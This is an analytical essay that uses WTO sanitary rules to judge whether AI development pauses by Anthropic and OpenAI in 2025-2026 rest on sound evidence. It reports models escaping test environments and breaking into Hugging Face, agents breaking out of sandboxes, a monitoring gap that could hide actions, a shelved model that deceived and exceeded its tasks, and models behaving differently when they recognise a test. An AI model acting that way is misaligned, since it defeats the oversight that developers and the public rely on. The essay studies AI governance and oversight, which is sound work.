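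Some members have promised to do so. Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which a group including the EU, China and Brazil set up in 2020, arbitrators hear appeals between participants. By March 2026 the MPIA had 61 of the WTO's 166 members and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argued there that the number of appeals is the wrong measure of success, because the main benefit is the promise not to appeal into the void. She has a point, because a losing government gains little from an appeal that arbitrators will decide on its merits. But joining is voluntary, so the governments most inclined to appeal into the void can stay out.

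Okonjo-Iweala also disputes that the system has failed. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports that in October 2026 she called this claim the system's "most frustrating myth" and pointed to the work of committees, bilateral talks and panels. In the two years to March 2026, members brought 22 new disputes, accepted five panel reports without appeal and settled eight other cases. These figures show that governments still find the procedure useful, but they are less informative about the hard cases, where a government is determined to keep a measure and does not want to settle.

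The WTO's dispute settlement system seems unlikely to be repaired soon. Talks on reforming it resumed in June 2026, but the four tracks the WTO (2026) listed in October for its wider reform did not include dispute settlement.

For health measures, appealing into the void protects honest and dishonest governments alike. If the Appellate Body had already been out of action in 1998, Australia could have appealed the salmon panel's report and kept its ban with no binding finding against it. Korea could have done the same in 2018 and reached almost the result it got by winning, except that the accusation that its measures were a disguised restriction would have gone unanswered. Only a government with a sound case loses anything by such an appeal, because it gives up the chance to clear its name.

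### What trade statistics can reveal

Statistics can cover thousands of measures, compared with a handful in litigation, and may show whether governments use health rules more when they have a commercial reason to. This would help because a needless health rule is hard to expose case by case. A 1998 WTO guide, reprinted by Weiler and colleagues, calls such a rule a "particularly deceptive and difficult barrier to challenge" because of its technical complexity.

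The effect of disputed health rules on trade is easier to measure than the motive behind them. OECD's *Sanitary and phytosanitary approval procedures* examines the checks a product must pass before it can enter a market, like those Europe stalled for GM crops. It uses a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries trade from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. It finds that pairs of countries in which one had raised a concern at the WTO about the other's approval procedures traded 26 percent less on average than pairs with no such concern.

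The 26 percent gap shows that disputed approval procedures go together with much less trade, but it does not show why governments adopted them, so it is not an estimate of hidden protection. A procedure may reduce trade because it is slow, because officials designed it to be slow, or because the products really are risky. Exporters are also more likely to complain where they are already losing sales, so some of the gap may have come before the complaint. And governments do not bring every problem to the WTO, so the comparison group probably includes pairs with unreported barriers.

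Timing offers a more direct way to look for motive. A tariff cut exposes domestic producers to competition without making foreign food more dangerous. If governments then introduce more health measures on the same products, they may be replacing one form of protection with another. A recession allows a similar comparison, since producers want more protection when sales fall, but the downturn doesn't affect the bacteria in imported fish. A rise in border rejections during a recession would therefore look suspicious, particularly if inspectors turned away more shipments without testing them.

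Both patterns can also have innocent causes. Lower tariffs bring in more goods from more suppliers, some new to the market, and therefore more pests and contaminated shipments. A government that adds inspections after a tariff cut may be responding to this increase. Complaints are even harder to interpret, because a strict health rule hardly matters to exporters while a high tariff keeps them out. Once the tariff falls, the same rule blocks their sales, and they complain about it even though the importing government has done nothing new. In a recession, struggling exporters may neglect hygiene, which would raise rejections for good reason.

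Researchers can narrow these possibilities by controlling for import volume, comparing products that compete with domestic goods to products that do not, and separating new measures from complaints about old ones. If measures still multiplied only where domestic producers faced new competition, hidden protection would be the most likely explanation for at least part of the increase.

Even then, the result would apply to the group of measures, not to any one of them. Suppose that governments normally adopt 60 health measures a year on certain products, and adopt 100 in the year after a tariff cut. If nothing else could explain the difference, 40 of the measures would be extra. But nobody could tell from these numbers which 40 they were, and some of them might address a real danger that officials had previously been too busy or too indifferent to deal with. A panel that condemned any one of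 the 100 on this evidence alone would be wrong more often than right. Adjudicators can use such statistics to decide when to look harder, but to judge a particular case they still need the assessment, the treatment of comparable risks and the record of the decision.

### The complaints that never reach a panel

The disputes in the table are also a poor sample of governments' disagreements over health rules. Most such disagreements go to the SPS Committee, where any member can raise a "specific trade concern" about another's measure. Other members often join in, and the governments involved usually agree to exchange information and talk privately. The WTO (2016) counted 403 of these concerns between 1995 and the end of 2015, the period in which all eight WTO disputes in the table began.

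WTO members notify far more SPS measures than they raise concerns about. *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (Food Safety News, 2025) reports that members notified 2,147 new or changed measures in 2024 and raised 23 new concerns. That is about one new concern for every 93 notifications, although some concerns relate to older or unnotified measures. Members discussed 80 concerns that year, then a record, and reported 41 as resolved.

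A concern may count as "resolved" because the importing government dropped an unjustified rule, or because the exporter accepted a justified one, met its terms or found another market. The figure is therefore evidence that talking works, but not that the Committee separates real dangers from pretexts. Some concerns also last for years. Members had raised import restrictions over BSE, or mad cow disease, 53 times since June 2004. The Committee's workload has also grown, from 71 concerns in November 2025 to 76 in March 2026 and 79 in June, according to Food Safety News' *Trade concerns rise again at WTO meeting* (2026). The increase could mean more bad rules, more rules of every kind or more governments willing to speak up.

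Litigation is slow and expensive, so a government will usually turn a concern into a dispute only if it expects to win and the market is worth the trouble. This selection alone could explain why defenders lose so often. Sound measures may rarely reach a panel because trading partners who have seen the risk assessment decide not to challenge them.

Selection also affects which pretexts reach a panel. A government may give up a crude pretext in the Committee once others ask for its evidence, and it may never be challenged over a skilful one that is backed by a respectable study and applied consistently. The panels are left with the cases in between, where the complainant sees a weakness and the defender still thinks the measure worth defending.

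A country's power also affects which barriers are challenged. The United States and the EU have filed 124 and 114 WTO complaints of all kinds, more than any other members, according to Mail & Guardian. When China obstructed Lithuanian food after the quarrel over Taiwan, the EU took the matter to the WTO, as Prévost notes. A country of Lithuania's size outside such a bloc would have had to decide on its own whether to bring a case against a market as large as China. If it had not, the barrier would not appear in the record of disputes, even if its purpose was plainly political.

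## AI pauses of 2025 and 2026: would their evidence meet the SPS tests?

No government appears to have defended an AI halt before a trade panel. The closest examples are decisions by two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, to restrict or stop several of their own systems between May 2025 and November 2026. The companies published some of their reasons. The SPS rules do not bind companies, but they offer a way to judge those reasons. Article 5.1 requires an assessment of the specific risk for a lasting measure, while Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure on less evidence if the government keeps investigating and reviews the measure.

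Both companies stopped their own work, so no co-owner lost anything and nobody had much reason to allege a pretext. The decisions therefore show what evidence a member of a shared AI lab might have for a halt, but they show little about how its partners could detect a dishonest one.

### Safeguards adopted ahead of the evidence

Anthropic ranks its precautions by AI Safety Level (ASL). Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models that reach set capability thresholds. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, which it had not used before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes safeguards meant to make it harder for people to use the model for catastrophic harm and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make it work.

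Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed this protection. It had cleared an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but thought progress was fast enough for the next models to need more. Its policy applies the stronger safeguards until the company has established that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

The safeguards restricted Opus 4 but did not halt it. Filters block a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls protect the model's weights. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the ordinary second level. The company promised to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might relax the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding.

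A government that restricted imports on this basis would fail Article 5.1, because it would have no finding that the danger existed. It would have a stronger case under Article 5.7, because Anthropic admitted the gap in its evidence and named the question it still had to answer. Under Article 5.6, a member that wanted to stop a similar model completely would have to explain why milder measures, such as filters and tighter security, were not enough. It might be able to do so, because Anthropic expected people to find new ways round the filters.

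### From "cannot rule out" to a finding in 25 days

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

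Internal tests from the preceding few days, together with expert assessments, triggered the pause. OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before it published. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and continued the work that did. It also extended its monitoring and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

Astra had a perfect score on an existing test of attacks on known flaws, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate expert assessments, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in well-protected software. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

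These 25 days resemble a provisional measure under Article 5.7. OpenAI lacked the evidence for a firm conclusion, acted on what it had, looked for the missing information and then decided. Unlike Japan in the codling moth dispute, it ran tests on the open question. The restriction was also narrow, which would have made it easier to defend against partners who wanted the work to continue.

The finding of danger did not prolong the pause. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later because it considered the new safeguards sufficient. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent got past this first safeguard, so OpenAI also relied on filters and monitoring, and initially limited advanced cyber work to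 a small group of testers.

A partner with a lower tolerance for risk could accept all these figures and still oppose the release. A review of a provisional halt must therefore settle both whether the danger is real and whether the safeguards reduce it to a level the members have agreed on. OpenAI answered both questions itself while it had a commercial interest in releasing the model. In a shared AI lab, members that want to resume work would have a similar interest, so partners need protection from careless restarts as well as pretextual halts.

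### Pauses after models escaped

Astra's restrictions overlapped with a pause that had a different cause. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its research clusters from running frontier models in ways that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

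Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the result as a pause in frontier training, but some parts of the pause lasted longer than others. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August and was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September.

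The evidence for this pause was in one respect stronger than anything Japan had against American apples, because the models had already caused the kind of harm that the pause was meant to prevent. A single escape proves that the danger exists, though not how often others would follow. OpenAI's later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, which supported a pause in research environments more than a withdrawal of the products.

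The conditions for restarting were less clear. OpenAI required better isolation, wider monitoring and "stronger evidence" that models behaved as intended, but it did not publish how much evidence would be enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. His criticism would matter more in a shared AI lab, where partners would need to know what they had to show before work could resume.

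One of OpenAI's new rules sets a clear condition. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. Otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. A rule like this would be hard to use as a pretext because no member chooses when the halt happens, although whoever sets the alarm's sensitivity would still have some control. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

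Despite the improved defences, there was another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

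An assessment of AI escape needs this kind of deliberate search for new routes and an independent check of the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

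### A shelved release and a delay without an incident

On 28 September, while training was still suspended, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking for further instructions.

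The decision stopped one public release. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 family the week before and said more would follow soon. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in the same article that the company sets an "extremely high bar" for models it gives to users.

Europe's early hormone studies were too general, but OpenAI had evidence about the specific model it was holding back. However, it did not clearly explain what standard the model had to meet. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company's verdict, which does not specify how much deception would have been acceptable. The model deceived more than the previous one, but that does not establish how likely serious harm was. Under Article 5.5, a complainant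 could ask whether any model already on sale behaved just as badly. OpenAI might reply that GPT-6.1 Astra was built to do more complex work with less human help, so the same fault could do more damage. That would be a good reason, but a member of a shared AI lab would need to state it explicitly and support it with evidence.

Anthropic's latest decision had even less to do with a particular danger, since no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, while Anthropic improved its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably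 it acts as people intend. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the size of AI's risks as something developers can change by how they build it.

The delay was partial, since smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety-related work and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. That number might support an assessment of the risk of theft only if somebody showed how many of the vulnerabilities could have helped a thief. Otherwise, Anthropic had raised its level of protection without identifying a specific risk.

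The delay had a review date, because Anthropic said it would extend the pause if it was not satisfied by January. Partners in a shared AI lab might prefer such a halt to an open-ended one with better evidence.

It is also hard to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes and is not evidence of Anthropic's motive, but it shows that partners cannot assume a halt is honest just because it looks damaging to whoever orders it.

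If governments had taken comparable decisions about imports, an adjudicator might have reached roughly these results.

| Decision | Duration | Article 5.1: lasting measure | Article 5.7: provisional measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | No end date | Fails: no finding that the model needed them | Probably passes while testing continues |
| Restrictions on Astra | 25 days until the finding | Fails at first; the finding could support lasting limits on cyber use | Passes |
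| Pause after the Hugging Face incident | Two weeks for some training, longer for other work | Uncertain: proven escape, but no published likelihood | Probably passes |
| September training pause | 11 days | Uncertain, for the same reason | Probably passes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra kept from release | No announced end | Doubtful: specific evidence, but no clear standard or likelihood | Doubtful: no announced plan for review |
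| Delay of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Fails: no specific risk identified | Doubtful: a review date, but no stated gap in the evidence |

Several of these decisions look sensible even where their evidence might not meet the SPS tests. A company can stop its own product because its managers are uneasy, without fully explaining why to anyone. A member that stopped its partners' work would have to give them a full explanation, so it would need better records than these companies have published.

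### Can anyone estimate the likelihood of harm?

The SPS Agreement has two definitions of risk assessment, and the evidence on Astra would fare differently under each. The definition for food requires a potential for harm, which OpenAI's Critical threshold shows by describing what a model can do with the right tools and access. The definition for pests and diseases requires the likelihood of harm, so an assessor would also have to estimate how likely someone was to obtain that access, defeat the safeguards and cause damage. A model that escapes resembles a pest in that it must get out, survive elsewhere and spread. If the founders of a shared AI lab adopted the stricter definition for every danger, they would exclude many halts that capability tests alone could support.

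Some tests do produce frequencies. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding system to see whether the models would attack the targets instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that the models were tested without their cyber safeguards and that the figures do not describe normal use.

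Even a perfect test result leaves some risk. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 independent tests, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence (the usual rule is to divide three by the number of tests). At that rate, it could misbehave 10,000 times in a million similar tasks. More tests would lower the limit, but only if the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

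That condition may not hold, because some models can recognise when someone is testing them and, unlike an apple under inspection, might behave differently. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what its alignment results can show. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own programming work, and monitors flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as many times as GPT-5.6 Sol. Realistic tasks are probably harder to recognise as tests, but the flags count only the misbehaviour that the monitors caught. If a model hides its faults whenever it detects a test, repeating the test will mostly make assessors more confident in a wrong answer.

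The wider science of AI evaluation has similar problems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that small changes in a test's wording can significantly alter the results, and that nobody can anticipate every way a system might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

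Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one which passes may still be harmless. For example, a system that answers biology questions well may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could complete the dangerous task with AI help. Such a trial would satisfy an SPS panel better than a quiz, but it could take far longer than OpenAI's 25 days. Righetti's argument about failed tests also depends on whether the testers drew out everything the model could do.

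### Should policy wait for better evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK's institute published in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early, on limited evidence, may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed to a preventable danger.

There are good reasons to wait. A halt delays useful work, and one based on a mistaken theory of the danger may not reduce it. A weak evidence requirement also helps dishonest members, because almost any frontier model gives someone grounds for worry. Surveys cannot supply the missing evidence. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. That is a reason to investigate, but like Dr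 Lucier's estimate in the hormones dispute, it is expert opinion rather than research on the specific risk.

The reply is that a high standard of proof favours inaction, particularly when the people who profit from a technology produce most of the evidence about it. A developer that did not test for a danger could then point to the lack of proof. Scholefield and colleagues note that Righetti assumes policymakers will have to prove models dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil, who have written AI treaty proposals, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". But nobody yet knows how to produce conclusive evidence of safety, so a strict version of Miotti and Wasil's rule could stop every frontier model.

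The difficulty of the dilemma depends largely on how long the missing evidence takes to obtain. OpenAI needed less than four weeks to find out whether Astra had a dangerous ability, so a restriction during that time was a relatively small burden and the dilemma almost disappeared. Finding out whether a model will behave well when it believes nobody is watching is much harder, and a halt that lasted until somebody did so might last for years. Article 5.7 does not solve that problem, but it requires governments to keep investigating, which makes it a better compromise than either waiting for proof or stopping indefinitely.

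Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. According to WPXI, METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An assessment of one model may therefore be a poor guide to the next, whether the result was alarming or reassuring.

### What could take the place of the food-safety standards?

No body sets agreed limits on danger for AI as Codex does for food, but several institutions could do part of that job.

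National AI safety institutes have the most relevant expertise. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in the UK, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, many of which joined an international network in November 2024. Their proposed treaty would have such a network oversee audits of powerful models and pause development if the risks were unacceptable. That network would have more power than Codex, which sets standards but cannot close a market. A member's own institute would have a conflict of interest in judging that member's halt, so institutes from other countries, or from outside the lab, would have to judge it.

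Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) depend less on individual governments. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. An auditor can check whether a lab follows these procedures. But the standard sets no maximum level of dangerous ability, so a lab could comply fully and still build a model that ought to be stopped.

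The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with frontier models. Companies can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models define in advance which risks they would accept, then assess their models against those criteria. Setting criteria in advance would answer the main objection to OpenAI's unexplained "bar". But developers write their own criteria, so two companies could follow the code and reach opposite decisions about similar models. Non-European members of a shared AI lab might also object to a standard they had no part in writing.

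Limits on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, are the closest thing AI has to a numerical standard. Scholefield and colleagues compare proposed international thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Compute is fairly easy to measure and tends to rise with a model's abilities, but better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less of it. A threshold can identify which models need an assessment, but it cannot show that a particular model is dangerous, so exceeding it should not be enough to justify a lasting halt.

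Governments could also create official testers. Amodei's November essay calls for mandatory tests by public agencies or organisations they license, and for independent evaluators with access similar to employees'. Licensed testers could produce the evidence that a shared AI lab needs, but members would still have to agree on which results justify a halt.

That agreement may be easier to reach for one narrow danger at a time, as Codex does when it sets limits for individual substances in food. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which are tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. Members of a shared AI lab could use such a system to state which kinds of jailbreak they would tolerate, and for how long, before any of them had a reason to call for a halt.

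## A halt clause for a shared AI lab, modelled on the SPS rules

Members of a shared AI lab can agree in advance on some dangers they will not tolerate, but they also need a rule for dangers nobody has foreseen. The draft clause below adapts the SPS rules to provide one. It is an invented illustration. No government has proposed it, and it appears in no published proposal.

Niu (2007), in *Can Article 5.7 of the WTO SPS Agreement be a Model*, similarly proposed that countries use the four conditions of Article 5.7 to apply precaution outside trade. Niu favoured these conditions because about 150 WTO members had already accepted them and had a decade's experience with them, while rival schemes seemed too idealistic or too complicated (one had ten elements). Niu was thinking of environmental and health measures, which a country usually takes for its own territory. A halt in a shared lab also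 stops the other owners' work, so the clause needs stricter limits than Niu's proposal.

### The draft clause

1. **Right to halt (Article 2.1).** Any member may halt all or part of the lab's work on an AI system if it reasonably believes that the work could cause serious harm. The halt takes effect at once.
2. **Specific risk (Articles 5.1 and 5.8).** Within three days, the member shall name the system and the harm it fears, describe each step by which the system could cause that harm, and give its evidence for each step.
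3. **Provisional halt (Article 5.7).** If the evidence does not yet allow an adequate risk assessment, the member shall list the gaps, begin tests to fill them within two weeks, and report every 30 days. The halt ends after 90 days unless independent reviewers find that the member is carrying out the tests and needs more time.
4. **Lasting halt (Article 5.1).** A member may continue a halt beyond that only if a risk assessment supports it. The assessment shall evaluate how likely the harm is and how far each available safeguard would reduce the risk. If the harm would be irreversible, specific evidence that every step is possible is enough. The member shall update the assessment every six months.
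5. **Agreed thresholds (Article 3.2).** Reviewers shall presume that a halt is justified if the system has crossed a danger threshold that the members adopted in advance.
6. **Narrowest sufficient halt (Articles 4, 5.6 and 6).** The halt shall stop no more work than the member's declared level of protection requires. If partners show that another safeguard achieves that level, the member shall accept it.
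7. **Consistency (Article 5.5).** The member shall apply the same level of protection to comparable systems that its government or companies are developing at home.
8. **No disguised advantage (Article 2.3).** No member may use a halt to gain a commercial or strategic advantage. Reviewers may consider the timing of the halt, unexplained changes in the member's assessment, and its treatment of comparable systems.

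Paragraph 1 deliberately sets a low bar by accepting scientific uncertainty as a reason to start a halt. Under WTO law, uncertainty alone does not justify a provisional measure. Niu would let it do so outside trade, by replacing "insufficient scientific evidence" with "lack of full scientific certainty". Paragraph 3 returns to the WTO condition for continuing a halt, so a member that is merely unsure can stop the work but must say what evidence is missing to keep it stopped.

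Independent reviewers decide whether the evidence is insufficient, because otherwise a member could always claim that it is. Niu raises this worry about a suggestion by Winickoff and colleagues that evidence is sufficient only if it addresses the risks a particular community cares about.

Paragraph 6 draws on two more SPS rules. Article 6 requires governments to adapt their measures to conditions in the region a product comes from, so disease in one province need not close a market to products from the whole country. Likewise, a fault in one of the lab's models would not justify stopping work on unrelated ones. Article 4 requires an importing government to accept an exporter's different safeguards if the exporter objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's level of protection. In return, the exporter must give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing.

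### Three invented halts

Suppose that Norland, Sudria and a third country, Velland, own a lab together.

Norland's evaluators find that the lab's new model switched off the log of its actions in 3 of 400 test runs. They do not know why. Norland fears that a model that can disable its own records could copy itself out of the lab unnoticed, so it halts training. Norland has evidence for the first step on this pathway, but none that the model would try to copy itself out or that it could.

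That is too little for a lasting halt, but enough for a provisional one. Norland states what it does not know and begins to investigate, adding a second, hidden log and watching what the model does after the first is disabled. It keeps the halt narrow by letting researchers continue to study a frozen copy of the model. It also runs the same tests on models from its own companies and suspends one that behaves similarly. After seven weeks, the tests show that a software fault had crashed the log, and Norland lifts the halt. Although the danger was not real, the halt was genuine, because "genuine" describes the member's reason for acting, not whether its fear was correct.

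Sudria's largest AI company is about to launch a product, and the shared lab plans to release a better one in the same month. Sudria halts the lab's release, saying that the model could help amateurs make biological weapons. Its evidence is a set of general papers on AI and biology and the model's high score on a biology quiz. Neither shows that the model would help an amateur complete the practical steps of making one of these weapons.

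Sudria's halt fails on almost every point. Sudria calls the halt provisional, but the only test it proposes would take two years. It also rejects a filter for dangerous biology questions without explaining why the filter would not work, and its own company is selling a model that scores just as well on the quiz.

A more careful government could have commissioned a respectable study and proposed a shorter test. But the consistency rule would still have required it to take its own company's model off the market, which would defeat the purpose of the halt. The rule therefore discourages this kind of pretext even when the science looks good.

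Velland runs a national AI programme that is about six months behind the shared lab. In March, its evaluators discover that the lab's model can break into well-protected computer networks without human help. Velland says nothing until September, when its own programme receives a large delivery of chips. It then reveals the March results and halts further training at the lab until the lab has better security against theft, which will take five months. Outside experts repeat the tests and confirm the danger. They also agree that milder measures would not protect the model from a well-equipped thief.

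Velland's halt may well pass. The evidence is specific, the assessment is sound and no narrower measure achieves the declared level of protection. The halt is also consistent, because Velland's own models cannot yet break into such networks and so do not pose a comparable danger. A programme that is behind its rivals will often have this defence. The timing looks suspicious, but that is not enough on its own to show that the halt is a pretext.

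### Real evidence with a strategic motive

Upholding the halt is defensible because the model is dangerous whatever Velland's motive, and striking the halt down to punish that motive would expose everyone to a real risk. The clause tests a member's reasons and conduct, and Velland has good reasons for the halt. Its partners can fairly object to its conduct, because Velland hid the danger for six months and then profited from it.

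How much Velland gains from a halt depends on how long it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader's advances, but it has less to learn as the gap closes. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in only 4.4 months. In this model, a five-month halt would let Velland catch up only if the new chips gave it about as much compute as the lab has.

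These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates. They may understate Velland's speed, since a co-owner can study the lab's methods directly. Short halts can also help a follower. Gan finds that even if the leader slows down too little to lose its lead, the follower will need less time to catch up later.

Two additions to the clause would reduce the reward without requiring anyone to prove a motive. The clause could require members to disclose evidence of a serious danger within days of finding it, which would have forced Velland to speak in March. It could also bar a member that calls a halt from advancing any of its own models beyond the shared model while the halt lasts, so Velland could catch up with the shared model but not overtake it.

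The ceiling also makes an honest halt more burdensome for the member that calls it. The ceiling would not help if the programme that benefited belonged to a friendly country outside the lab.

Some proposals for joint projects would leave members with little work at home to compare. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a project with a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Scholefield and colleagues describe Tolga Bilge's proposal for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would be the only body allowed to build models trained with more than 10²³ operations. Under such a monopoly, no company would have a competing frontier model to protect, so a member would have less reason to call a halt like Sudria's. But a member that hoped to catch up would have to run its programme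 in secret, and a comparison limited to declared projects would miss it.

### How often would reviewers be wrong?

Reviewers cannot observe motives, so they will strike down some genuine halts and uphold some pretextual ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80 of every 100 halts are genuine, and that reviewers uphold 90 percent of the genuine halts and 30 percent of the pretextual ones. They would then strike down 8 genuine halts and uphold 6 pretextual ones.

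They then uphold 72 genuine halts and 6 pretextual ones, and strike down 8 genuine halts and 14 pretextual ones. So 92 percent of the halts they uphold are genuine, but so are 36 percent of the halts they strike down. The following table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | Upheld, per 100 halts | Share of these that are genuine | Struck down, per 100 halts | Share of these that are genuine |
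|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of halts genuine; reviewers uphold 90% of genuine and 30% of pretextual halts | 78 | 92% | 22 | 36% |
| Same reviewers, 50% of halts genuine | 60 | 75% | 40 | 12.5% |
| Same reviewers, 95% of halts genuine | 87 | 98% | 13 | 73% |
| 80% genuine; stricter reviewers uphold 70% and 10% | 58 | 97% | 42 | 57% |
| 80% genuine; more lenient reviewers uphold 98% and 60% | 90 | 87% | 10 | 17% |

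The more honest the members are, the weaker a lost case is as evidence of bad faith. If 95 percent of halts are genuine, almost three-quarters of those that reviewers strike down are genuine too, so partners who treated every defeat as proof of bad faith would usually be wrong.

Governments would not agree on the starting figure either, because some already suspect each other of pretexts. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose writing group came mostly from Chinese institutions, criticises strategic measures taken "under the guise of 'technology control'". The governments that restrict chip exports would say their security concerns are real. If they and their critics shared a lab, each side might estimate that far fewer than 80 percent of the other's halts were genuine.

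### Which mistake costs more?

Without review, all 100 halts would stand. The reviewers in the first row end 14 pretextual halts but also 8 genuine ones. They do more good than harm only if wrongly ending a genuine halt does less than 1.75 times as much harm as leaving a pretextual one in place (14 divided by 8). The lenient reviewers end 8 pretextual halts and only 1.6 genuine ones, which raises that limit to 5 times. The strict reviewers end 18 pretextual halts and 24 genuine ones, which lowers it to 0.75 times, so they help only if ending a genuine halt is the less harmful mistake by at least that margin.

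The ratio depends on how often a genuine halt prevents a catastrophe. Suppose a halt loses the partners one unit of work and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage. If one genuine halt in 100 would have prevented a catastrophe, wrongly ending a genuine halt does 10 units of damage on average and recovers one unit of work, a net loss of 9. At a ratio of 9, even the lenient reviewers do more harm than good. If only one genuine halt in 1,000 would have prevented a catastrophe, the expected damage equals the work recovered, and strict review is best.

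In Gan's main scenario, AI development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also considers 25 percent. Both figures are assumptions, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.
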